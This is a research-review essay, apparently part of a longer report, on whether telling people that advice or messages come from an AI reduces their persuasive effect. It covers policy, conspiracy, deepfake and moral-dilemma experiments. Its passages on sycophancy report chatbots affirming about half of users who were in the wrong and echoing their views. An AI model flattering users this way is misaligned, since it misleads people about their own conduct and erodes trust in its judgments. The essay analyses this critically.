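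Praise can also work on people who have reason to discount it. Fogg and Nass (*Silicon sycophants*, 1997) had 41 people work with a computer that gave them one of three kinds of feedback. People responded about as positively to flattery as to praise they knew to be sincere. This suggests that the pattern is older than chatbots, though with so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

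Ibrahim and colleagues suggest instead that sycophancy may influence people by making them feel understood, validated and cared for. Their warnings left those feelings almost unchanged, which could be why people stayed as sure of themselves as before. If these feelings help convince people that they were right, a label that weakens them should also make people less sure.

The evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Yin and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues found that people feel less supported when they think an AI is replying, but neither team asked whether people felt less justified. Cheng and colleagues did ask and found that the label had no significant effect, which counts somewhat against the idea that sycophancy works mainly through comfort. But if comfort accounts for only a fifth of sycophancy's effect, their experiment was too small to reliably detect the change, even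 if the label had removed all of the comfort.

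## Does an AI label weaken persuasion on politics and matters of fact?

An AI label usually leaves a political message about as persuasive as it would be without one, even when the label makes readers doubt the message's accuracy. The evidence on conspiracy theories is more mixed. One experiment found no detectable effect of the label, while another found that a chatbot had about two-fifths less influence when people knew it was an AI.

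These experiments are relevant to moral advice because policy disputes mix values with facts. Whether colleges should pay student-athletes depends partly on how salaries would affect college sport and partly on whether it is fair to profit from unpaid players. Someone who changes their mind may have changed their moral view, their factual beliefs or both. In most of the experiments, researchers recorded people's opinions before and after the message, which makes small effects easier to detect.

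But persuasion on politics and matters of fact is only partly comparable to moral advice. Evidence about a vaccine is equally strong whoever presents it. A chatbot has little such evidence to offer a woman deciding whether to tell her brother about his wife's affair, so she has to rely more on its judgment. A label could therefore matter more to her than to someone reading about drug imports.

### Policy messages

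The most direct test is *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, the study had 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), importing medicines, salaries for college athletes, and the legal liability of social media platforms. One message was titled "College athletes should be paid salaries," according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025).

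Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message about it. Some, chosen at random, read that the message came from an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", others read that it came from a human policy expert with the same training, and the rest learned nothing about its source. The messages shifted opinion by an average of 9.74 points. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it.

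| Comparison | Difference in opinion change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| The same, only people who believed the label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |
| AI label against no label | 0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Gallegos and colleagues tested whether the result depended on party, education, age, knowledge of the topic or experience with AI. It depended only on age, with older people responding less well to the AI label than to the human one.

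This is good evidence that a label doesn't remove most of a message's influence, but weaker evidence that it has no effect. The sample was large enough to reliably detect a difference of 3 points, nearly a third of the average shift. The first interval includes reductions of up to 30%, so it is compatible with both no effect and the one-fifth reduction in the pooled trolley results.

The estimate for people who believed the label, −1.82, is close to a fifth of the average shift. But this analysis excluded 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. As in the trolley experiments, uneven exclusions could have created part of the gap.

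Compared with no label, the AI label had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero. This is the comparison most relevant to disclosure laws. However, 31% of readers who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, compared with 94.6% of those who saw the AI label, so the label changed the beliefs of roughly 64% of readers. If it worked only by changing those beliefs, the effect of knowing the source could be about one and a half times as large as the interval allows, and a loss of more than a quarter is again possible.

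The word "expert" makes this comparison harder to interpret. Gallegos and colleagues chose it because AI companies describe their models that way, and because it kept the AI and human labels parallel. But readers in the unlabeled group saw no mention of expertise. If "AI" made the message less persuasive and "expert" made it more persuasive, the two effects could have cancelled out. A message labeled only "generated by AI" might have been less persuasive.

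Everyone in the experiment read a message, so some of the 9.74 points may come from participants being asked twice or wanting to please the researchers. If so, the messages' true influence was smaller, and the label could have removed a larger share of it.

The topics were also ones on which few people have firm views. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that AI-written messages can shift opinion on more divisive policies too, including a ban on assault weapons. A label might matter more on such policies, because people who want to reject an argument could use its source as a reason.

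### Arguing with conspiracy theorists

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested the AI label in conversation. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief over two rounds. Participants thought they were talking either to an AI or to an "expert", which implied a human but didn't explicitly mean one. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot wrote in a humanlike style.

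Among the 955 people in the analysis, confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot persuades people with facts and evidence, and that a human who supplied the same material would do as well.

They support this with a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data. It favours the model without label or style by about 518,000 to 1. But the other model had six extra terms: label, style, and four interactions involving them. If each term contributed equally, the evidence against any one of them would be only about 9 to 1.

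Judging from the published figures, the margin of error on the difference between the two kinds of belief was about 2.4 points. The margin for the label's effect should be similar, since both comparisons split the sample roughly in half. Confidence fell by 7 to 8 points on average, so a label that made the fall a fifth smaller would reduce it by about 1.5 points, too little for this experiment to detect reliably.

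The "expert" label also did not convince everyone. In comments at the end, 45% of the people who saw it clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

A newer experiment found a clear difference. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the US and UK with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had them debate a conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

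Ballot and colleagues found that confidence in the theory fell by 7 points under the AI label and by about 13 under the human labels, a gap of 5.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2). Measured against a group who discussed something else, the effect of the AI-labeled conversations was about 43% smaller than that of the human-labeled ones. The researchers had expected the AI label to help, because people might feel less judged by a machine.

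Some of that gap may come from how the researchers selected participants. They removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 under the human labels, but did no similar screening under the AI label. People who saw through the deception were probably more sceptical in general. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, including them would have cut the average fall under the human labels to just under 9 points and the gap to less than 2. That assumption is extreme, but even a milder one would shrink the gap noticeably. Ballot and colleagues checked that the people they removed were similar in initial beliefs, age and education to those they kept, but the two groups could still have differed in how easily they were persuaded.

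The two conditions also differed in more than the label, because the researchers added a backstory and delayed the replies to make the human partner believable. Under both labels, a second copy of the model rewrote the replies to sound human, which made them blunter. That bluntness may have seemed more natural from a journalist than from a chatbot.

If the gap is real, Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why Boissin and colleagues did not find it. People may have grown more wary of chatbots, and they may pay more attention to the source when their own health is at stake. The first explanation would make the older null results a poor guide to the present. If the second is right, labels could also matter for moral advice, since people usually ask about situations in their own lives. No study has directly tested either explanation.

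Some other evidence suggests a human advantage. Boissin and colleagues cite *Artificial Influence?*, a study of 1,690 Americans with false or unsupported beliefs, as having found that corrections were more persuasive when people credited them to a human expert. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people became less certain of their beliefs whether they thought they were talking to an expert, a layperson or ChatGPT. A label can reduce a chatbot's influence and still leave most of it, so both findings can be true.

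In the COVID-19 experiment, people saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. These ratings came after the debate, so people may have called the AI biased because it had failed to convince them. But a randomized experiment gives some support to the idea that perceived bias matters. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party before the chatbot tried to correct a misconception they held about economics. Everyone knew they were talking to ChatGPT, but the strongest warning still cut its influence by 28%.

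### Doubting the text without changing one's mind

Labels have a more consistent effect on whether people believe a text is accurate. Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) found that readers were sceptical of headlines with this label even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The paper's explanation is that readers take the label to mean that an AI produced the story with no human involved. A newspaper that used AI only to polish a headline could therefore lose trust by labelling it.

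Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, measured belief in a text and support for a policy in the same experiment. They showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article.

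| Outcome | Effect of the label | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy of the article | −0.163 | 5 points |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | −0.096 | 4 points |
| Support for the policy | −0.022 (not significant) | 5 points |

The effect on support was small, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.06. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that labels affect how people evaluate a text but not their more stable political attitudes.

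Another possibility is that the article persuaded no one, which would have left the label no influence to reduce. Every group read the article, and nobody gave an opinion beforehand, so the data don't show how much it influenced readers. The label also came after the last paragraph, when readers had already taken in the argument.

Even if the article did persuade people, the loss of credibility may have been too small to have a detectable effect on their support, as with the sycophancy warnings.

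Still, there are good reasons to expect readers' belief in a text to differ somewhat from their support for its conclusion. When readers rate a text's accuracy, they are judging the text, and if they can't check its claims, the label is one of the few things they have to go on. Their support for basic income also depends on their politics, their finances and what they think people deserve. Readers may also find an argument sound on its own terms while doubting the figures around it.

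*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Warning readers beforehand reduced their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas correcting the article's specific errors did.

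An AI label meant to make readers more careful can also make them worse at telling true posts from false ones. In an experiment in China, 433 people rated the credibility of eight health posts, four true and four false, that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice saying that the content was AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of false ones.

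The researchers suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, which helps false claims that sound factual, and with coldness, which hurts good explanations. A simpler explanation is that the notice made people less sure of their judgment. The researchers had picked false posts that test readers found hard to believe and true posts that those readers found credible, so uncertainty would move both sets of ratings toward the middle. Eight posts are too few to establish a general pattern, and the researchers didn't measure whether readers changed their views about health.

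### How persuasive chatbots have become

The more persuasive chatbots are, the more it matters whether a label reduces their influence by a fifth, by two-fifths or not at all. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

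The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale and the AI moved it by 12.9, both compared with a conversation unrelated to politics. The AI also moved opinion 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so some of the claims that persuade people may be false.

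Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

Participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI, so the contest can't show what effect a label would have had. Many may have guessed, because the AI sent replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly. If a label cut the AI's influence by a fifth, the AI would still move opinion by about 10 points, more than the debaters did. A 43% cut, as in the COVID-19 experiment, would make it slightly less persuasive than the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues call the evidence that labels reduce AI's influence weak.

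People in that contest had agreed to spend about a quarter of an hour discussing a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 US voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's version covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

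The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) for the one open conversation.

Everyone in the experiment knew they were using a chatbot, so the result doesn't show that labels are harmless. It also doesn't show that openness makes a chatbot more persuasive, because the covert version not only hid its purpose but also presented far less argument. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the covert version's users never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. When it did, the discussion typically ran to about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

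The result shows that people can recognize an attempt to persuade them and still be persuaded. Participants rated the open chatbot as far more likely to be trying to change their minds than a chatbot that talked about autumn, yet it shifted their views substantially. To test whether recognizing the attempt makes people harder to persuade, researchers would have to keep the conversation the same and vary only what people know about the chatbot's purpose, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did in Britain.

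## Why do people mark down the adviser and still follow the advice?

An AI label usually lowers people's opinion of an adviser, but it has much less effect on the verdict they reach after reading the advice. The pooled trolley results suggest that advice loses about a fifth of its influence when people know that ChatGPT gave it. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people don't discount the advice more, and more than one may be right.

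### They already know it is a machine

People who already know they are talking to a machine learn nothing from a banner that says so, so the banner should change neither their opinion of the chatbot nor their verdict. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the plain AI banner changed neither, and none of its effects on ratings of the chatbot reached 0.08 standard deviations.

Prior knowledge can explain why reminders that advice comes from a machine do so little, but not why people follow an adviser they have just marked down. When a label lowers ratings, as in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which readers trusted a supposed AI less than a supposed person, it must have given some readers new information. The trolley analyses included only people who could correctly identify their adviser. If a banner changed the verdicts of people who already knew the source, prior knowledge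 would not explain the weak effect of reminders either.

### They weigh the words, not the speaker

Someone can think little of ChatGPT and still find its argument sound. The *elaboration likelihood model*, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, describes when people judge a message by its arguments. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) summarizes the model as predicting mainly that people who are able and motivated to think about a message respond to the strength of its arguments, whoever makes them. Other people rely on something easier to judge, such as the speaker's credibility.

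Adding an argument did not make advice much more influential in the May 2023 trolley experiment. Averaged over the two advisers, advice had an influence of 50 points with an argument and 56.5 without one. The published percentages imply a margin of error of roughly 9 points on that difference, so the argument is unlikely to have added more than about 3 points. The model could explain why the label matters so little if moral dilemmas make people think hard, but in that case the argument should have mattered a lot.

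The model also implies that the label should matter more when readers have no argument to weigh. Instead, the estimated loss was smaller for bare advice (5 points) than for advice with an argument (14 points), though the difference could easily be chance.

The arguments may have been too weak to add anything. Krügel and colleagues themselves call ChatGPT's arguments "well-phrased but not particularly deep". A recommendation without an argument may also prompt people to think of their own reasons. Researchers could test this by varying the quality of the argument. If a strong argument moved people no more than a weak one, the reasoning would not be why they follow the advice.

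How much credibility matters also depends on whether people already hold an opinion. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 54 datasets from experiments that compared credible sources with non-credible ones. People who were less able or less motivated to think relied more on credibility, but only if they had no prior attitude and couldn't form one from the message, and this effect faded quickly. A machine label might therefore matter more for an unfamiliar dilemma than for a quarrel in which the person has already taken a side. The results so far are compatible with that. Advice lost a modest amount of influence in the bridge dilemma and showed no detectable loss when a chatbot told people they were right, though the chatbot experiment was too small to rule out a similar loss.

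For validation, the content of the reply is a more promising explanation, because affirming replies tended to leave out the other person's side. But Cheng and colleagues did not test whether a bare "You were right", with no reasons given, would make people just as sure of themselves. If it did, the reasons could not be what convinces them.

### Any advice offers a way out

Krügel and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the finding that arguments added nothing. They argue that people welcome any recommendation that settles a dilemma, because choosing between two bad outcomes is distressing. Wolff similarly describes moral advice as a shortcut that saves effort, whether it comes from a human or an AI.

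Wolff links this to the low-effort side of the elaboration likelihood model, but the model doesn't fit well. According to it, people who avoid thinking hard should rely *more* on the speaker's credibility, so the machine label should matter a good deal. The explanation works only if people's shortcut is to follow the recommendation itself, regardless of who makes it.

It should then matter little whether the advice includes reasons, as the trolley experiment found. Advice should also have less influence on people who have already decided, because they no longer need a way out of the dilemma, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Wolff's fourth experiment, hardly anyone who had refused to push the man changed their mind when advised to push him, but people more readily reversed utilitarian choices and everyday decisions when the advice opposed them.

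Other results count against the idea that people will follow any advice that settles the choice for them. In the dilemmas about favouring a friend, participants ignored advice from a convicted criminal, although it would have settled the choice as well as anyone else's. However, Krügel and colleagues had not randomly assigned people to that adviser. In Wolff's first experiment, utilitarian advice had no clear effect, though it would have settled the choice just as well as advice to follow a rule. And when Wolff's human and AI advisers disagreed, participants went by what the advice said and how helpful they found it.

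Krügel and colleagues also inferred people's relief from the verdicts those people gave, rather than measuring it. In their review of earlier research, they note that people seek advice more readily when a task is difficult, but that researchers have not shown that people also use it more.

An experimenter could attribute the same recommendation to a coin toss. If people followed the coin about as often as they follow ChatGPT, they probably want to avoid deciding for themselves. If they ignored the coin, they must think ChatGPT's advice is worth something.

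This explanation fits poorly when people are seeking validation. The man who shouted at his sister has an answer in mind and hopes to hear it, rather than being torn between two terrible options.

### They justify the choice afterwards

After participants in the May experiment gave their verdicts, Krügel and colleagues also asked them to rate the adviser's moral authority and the plausibility of the advice, both from 0 to 6. The table covers participants who read advice with an argument. The last row is an estimate from the published averages and the share of people who followed each adviser.

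| Rating | ChatGPT | Moral adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Authority, among those who followed the advice | 2.79 | 3.19 |
| Plausibility, among those who followed the advice | 4.31 | 3.79 |
| Plausibility, among everyone | 3.95 | 3.76 |
| Plausibility, among those who went against the advice | about 3.1 | about 3.7 |

People who followed ChatGPT rated its authority lower than people who followed the moral adviser rated his, but they found the identical advice more plausible. The pattern was the same for bare advice, where ChatGPT scored 2.29 for authority and 3.49 for plausibility, and the moral adviser scored 2.83 and 3.13.

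Krügel and colleagues interpret this as *rationalization*, meaning that people choose first and find reasons later. In their view, people who have followed ChatGPT can't point to its authority as they could with a moral adviser, so they tell themselves that the advice was convincing.

The same ratings could arise without any rationalization. Suppose people follow a moral adviser partly out of respect, even when the advice doesn't convince them, but follow ChatGPT only when its advice convinces them. Fewer of ChatGPT's followers would then be unconvinced, so on average they would rate the advice as more plausible.

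Krügel and colleagues consider it unlikely that people followed ChatGPT because they found its advice more plausible, since random assignment should have made the groups alike. But random assignment only made the groups who read each adviser alike, and the people who chose to follow each one could still differ. The plausibility gap is 0.52 points among those who followed the advice and 0.19 among everyone who read it. Those who went against ChatGPT also seem to have found its advice less plausible than those who went against the moral adviser found theirs. This could be because people call advice implausible to justify rejecting it, or because they reject advice they find implausible.

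Researchers could ask some participants to rate the advice before giving a verdict, to test whether people follow advice because they find it plausible or rate it as plausible to justify having followed it. If those who later followed ChatGPT had already rated its advice as unusually plausible, they could not have been justifying their choice after the fact.

Even if people do rationalize, that would explain only how they describe their choice, not why they followed the advice. A machine's advice also doesn't always get higher ratings to make up for its lack of authority. In the reassurance experiment, people rated the AI's reply lower in quality than the identical human reply.

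### They don't notice the influence

People can't correct for an influence they don't notice. In the December 2022 trolley experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but only 67% thought the other participants would have. Most participants (79%) also considered themselves more ethical than the others.

The 80% figure looks like plain evidence that people underestimate the influence of advice, but it could be about right. On the bridge, 63% endorsed the sacrifice after ChatGPT argued for it and 25% after it argued against it. Let *b* be the percentage who would have endorsed it without advice, and suppose that nobody moved away from the advice. Then 63 − *b* percent of the first group changed their verdict because of the advice, and *b* − 25 percent of the second group did. If the groups are the same size, the average is

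[(63 − b) + (b − 25)] / 2 = 19%

whatever the value of *b*. So 81% of ChatGPT's readers could truthfully have said that they would have judged the same without it. For the moral adviser the figure is about 72%.

People's answers about what they would have decided without the advice are better evidence of whether they could see its effect on them. Krügel and colleagues used these answers to work out each person's imagined verdict. If people could see the effect, these verdicts would have been the same whichever way the adviser had argued. But they differed in the direction of the advice under both labels and in both dilemmas (p < 0.01 in all four comparisons). The number of people who admitted being swayed may have been roughly right, but many of them must have been people the advice had not swayed.

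The imagined verdicts followed the advice significantly less than the real ones in only one of the four cases, the bridge dilemma with the moral adviser. Participants there may have noticed the influence because it was so large. Those told that the advice came from ChatGPT made no detectable correction for its influence.

People think the verdict was their own, which helps explain why they don't go back and discount a machine's advice. It is less clear why they don't resist the advice while reading it, when they already know the source. Researchers could test whether this is because people don't realize how much the advice sways them, by showing them beforehand how strongly it had swayed others. If labeling the advice as a machine's still made as little difference, lack of awareness could not be the reason.

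Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a related reason why their sycophancy warnings had so little effect. People readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them personally, so they may assume a general warning is meant for somebody else. Influence may be especially hard to notice when a chatbot repeats what the user already thinks. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only echoing their own view.

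### A machine seems colder but more objective

An AI label might have two effects that cancel out. People may trust a machine less because it doesn't care about them, and more because it doesn't take sides. This explanation holds only if the label makes the adviser seem more objective and seeming objective makes the advice more influential.

Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence for the second step. In the experiment that varied the named source, the more objective people thought the adviser was, the more the affirming reply increased their certainty that they were right (interaction coefficient 0.72) and reduced their willingness to make repairs (−0.52).

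But people may call an adviser objective just because they agree with it. Those who agreed with the affirming reply would feel in the right, those who agreed with the critical reply would feel in the wrong, and both groups would call the adviser objective. The affirming reply would then appear to have more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, even if its perceived objectivity had influenced nobody. A better test would vary how objective the adviser seems, for instance by telling some participants that it had heard only one side.

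The first step is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people saw machines as more objective than humans, but in the COVID-19 experiment by Ballot and colleagues, people saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed humans. Labelling the chatbot as AI reduced its influence by about two-fifths in that experiment. If both findings hold up, perceived objectivity could explain why labels matter in some experiments and not in others, since people would discount a machine's advice only when they saw it as biased.

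An average near zero could also hide differences between people. In Wolff's third experiment, participants split almost evenly overall when an AI and a human disagreed, but those who were more accepting of AI were more likely to follow it. The cancelling explanation would be wrong if a label did not reduce the advice's influence but also did not make the adviser seem more objective.

### Discredited information keeps working

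People often go on using information after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. If this effect extends to advice, people might think less of the adviser but keep the view the adviser gave them.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this with fake confessions. A *deepfake* is an AI-made or AI-altered video of someone saying or doing something they never did. In two of the three experiments, participants watched a video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some viewers read beforehand that this video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

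In the second experiment, viewers rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with the warning and −0.29 in the control group. Compared with the control group, the video raised ratings by 2.43 points without the warning and 0.91 with it, so more than a third of its influence remained. The groups had fewer than 50 people each, so that fraction is imprecise.

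Disbelief in the warning may explain part of the effect, but it can't explain all of it. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said that the video was a deepfake, yet 28 of those 52 (54%) still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty, compared with 12% of the control group. In a third experiment, a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat. Because of the video, 87.5% of unwarned viewers and 56% of warned viewers believed the confession.

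The story may have encouraged these answers. Carter is fictional, and viewers knew almost nothing about him beyond his confession, so they may have treated it as a clue to the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people. Participants watched a deepfake video of a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. Even when they read a warning and heard that the witness had fraud convictions, the video kept about half the effect it had when they got no warning and heard that she was a respected doctor. One explanation is that people want a complete account of what happened, and without the accusation they no longer know who was driving.

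A moral dilemma has no culprit to identify, so that explanation doesn't carry over easily. An AI label also gives people less reason to ignore advice than a deepfake warning gives them to ignore a video, because machine-written advice may still be right, whereas the event in the video never took place. If the warning leaves a third or more of the video's influence in place, it would not be surprising for the label to leave four-fifths of the influence of the advice. To test whether continued influence explains the effect of moral advice, researchers could tell people, after they had read ChatGPT's recommendation, that it had been answering a different question. If the advice then lost all its influence, continued influence could not be the explanation.

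The timing of a notice may matter as well. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) had 435 people read a news report about the shutdown of a waterworks, in which one source made a claim and another retracted it. The sources were either credible journalists or less credible bloggers. Their credibility affected what readers went on believing if readers learned of it before each statement, but not if they learned of it straight afterwards. Readers seem to consider the source while forming a picture of events, and not to revise that picture later. An AI notice at the end of an article may therefore come too late to affect what readers believe.

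Time can also weaken a notice that worked at first. During the Second World War, researchers found that a US Army propaganda film had changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. This delayed increase became known as the *sleeper effect*. Later experiments on it usually paired a persuasive message with a reason to distrust it, such as an unreliable source. Kumkale and Albarracín explain that people may remember the message but stop connecting it with the reason for distrust, so the message becomes more persuasive.

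*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same idea to fake news tagged as "disputed". A reader who sees the story again without the tag may believe it.

The sleeper effect was hard to reproduce until *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reported 17 experiments on when it occurs. It appeared mostly when people learned the reason to distrust a message after they had received it. Chatbot users normally know the source before they read, so a sleeper effect is less likely. The effect also requires a notice that suppresses the message's influence at first. If an AI label removes only a fifth of the advice's influence, the sleeper effect could at most restore that fifth over the following weeks.

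### Which explanations fit dilemmas, and which fit validation?

For dilemmas, the evidence favours a narrower version of the way-out explanation. People who have not yet made up their minds tend to accept a recommendation from any adviser they have no strong reason to distrust. This would explain why adding arguments to the advice made no difference in the bridge dilemma, and why people followed ChatGPT but not a convict. It also fits the finding that people who had already refused to push the man rarely changed their minds, but it doesn't explain why advice overturned some other decisions much more easily. Under this explanation, the label could still reduce ChatGPT's influence a little, since people have somewhat more reason to distrust a chatbot than a moral adviser. Once people accept the advice, they regard the verdict as their own and have little reason to revisit it. The odd plausibility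 ratings may be due to rationalization, or to the fact that people chose whether to follow the advice.

The content of the reply better explains why validation sways users. The user already leans towards one answer, and the chatbot adds reasons for it while leaving out the other person's side. These reasons seem about as good from a machine as from a stranger, and users may not notice the chatbot's influence because it agrees with them. Users in a live chat also already know they are talking to an AI, so a plain AI banner adds no information. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the one about dilemmas, because no experiment has yet compared "You were right" with and without reasons.

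## How much should a rational listener care that the adviser is a machine?

A rational listener should care that an adviser is a machine only if machines are more or less likely to be right than the alternative adviser. Even then, it matters mainly when the listener is taking the adviser's word. People can therefore be reasoning well when the label has no effect on them. They make a mistake if they accept a verdict on trust despite having reason to think that machines get such verdicts wrong more often.

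### Arguments and testimony

Suppose the man who shouted at his sister asks ChatGPT whether he was wrong. If it answers only "You were right", that is *testimony*, a claim he has to take on the speaker's word. If it adds that he had reminded her twice about the time, it gives him part of an *argument*, which he can check and weigh for himself.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, holds that whether a listener is deferring depends on what sustains the belief. If advice prompts a belief but the listener then sees the reason for it, the listener is no longer deferring to anyone. The source should then hardly matter, because a good reason is still good when it comes from someone we distrust.

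Whether the adviser is a machine can still matter a little. Some arguments rest on facts the listener can't check, and any adviser chooses which reasons to mention. The listener needs to know something about the adviser to judge how much a reply leaves out.

Landes and colleagues tried to find out whether people weigh a chatbot's reasons or take its word. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger online for $300. In one experiment, 490 people in the UK first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. It gave some people useful answers and others absurd ones, such as dealing with a lazy project team through interpretive dance and potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useful adviser's quality at 38 and the absurd one's at −33.

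Everyone then read sensible advice about the dilemma, for or against the selfish option. Its influence was about 24 points on a 100-point scale when it came from the useful adviser and 29 when it came from the absurd one. Based on the published figures, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −5 to 15, so a terrible record reduced the adviser's influence by at most about a fifth.

People could reasonably ignore the adviser's record if they were weighing its reasons instead, so a further experiment with 663 people varied the reasons. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option with good reasons, no reasons, or ridiculous ones (laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated). The recommendation moved answers 6.9 points towards selfishness when it came without reasons, and 6.9 points away from it when the reasons were ridiculous. Good reasons did not work significantly better than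 none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot's moral advice as long as it "seems good enough".

The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The published averages imply that good reasons moved answers by about 10 points, or 3 more than the bare recommendation. The interval for that difference is roughly −1 to 7, so good reasons could have doubled the effect. The bare version also restated the dilemma, including the two prices, so readers had already seen the main argument for selling online. People seem to rely on the recommendation itself to some extent, but the experiment doesn't show that they ignore reasons.

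### What "you were right" is worth

For testimony, Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a listener should change their mind. In its odds form, it is

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for the verdict "you were right" is

P(adviser says it, if you were right) / P(adviser says it, if you were wrong)

Suppose the man gives himself a 50% chance of having been right, which is odds of 1 to 1. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots affirmed 51% of users whom Reddit's readers had judged to be in the wrong. If chatbots also affirm 90% of users who were in the right, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.51, or about 1.76. A chatbot's affirmation then raises the man's odds to 1.76 to 1, which is a probability of 1.76/2.76, or 64%.

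The table compares this with two invented advisers. In each case the man starts at 50%.

| Adviser | Affirms people in the right | Affirms people in the wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance he was right, after "you were right" | Chance he was right, after "you were wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical chatbot | 90% (assumed) | 51% | 1.76 | 64% | 17% |
| Discerning adviser | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
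| Pure flatterer | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% | Never says it |

Approval from a flatterer who always approves is worthless, because he would have given it whatever the person had done. A sycophantic chatbot's reassurance is weak evidence that the user was in the right, but its criticism is much stronger evidence of the opposite. Such a chatbot rarely criticizes people who were in the right, so someone who asks it about a quarrel should take "you were wrong" very seriously.

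The assumed 90% makes little difference. The man should end at 58% if chatbots affirmed only 70% of people in the right, and at 66% if they affirmed all of them. The 51% matters more. It comes from models of the GPT-4o generation, so a current model could deserve more trust or less. The calculation also treats Reddit's verdicts as correct.

The ratings that Cheng and colleagues collected don't translate into probabilities, so their experiments can't show whether people gave the reassurance more weight than it deserved.

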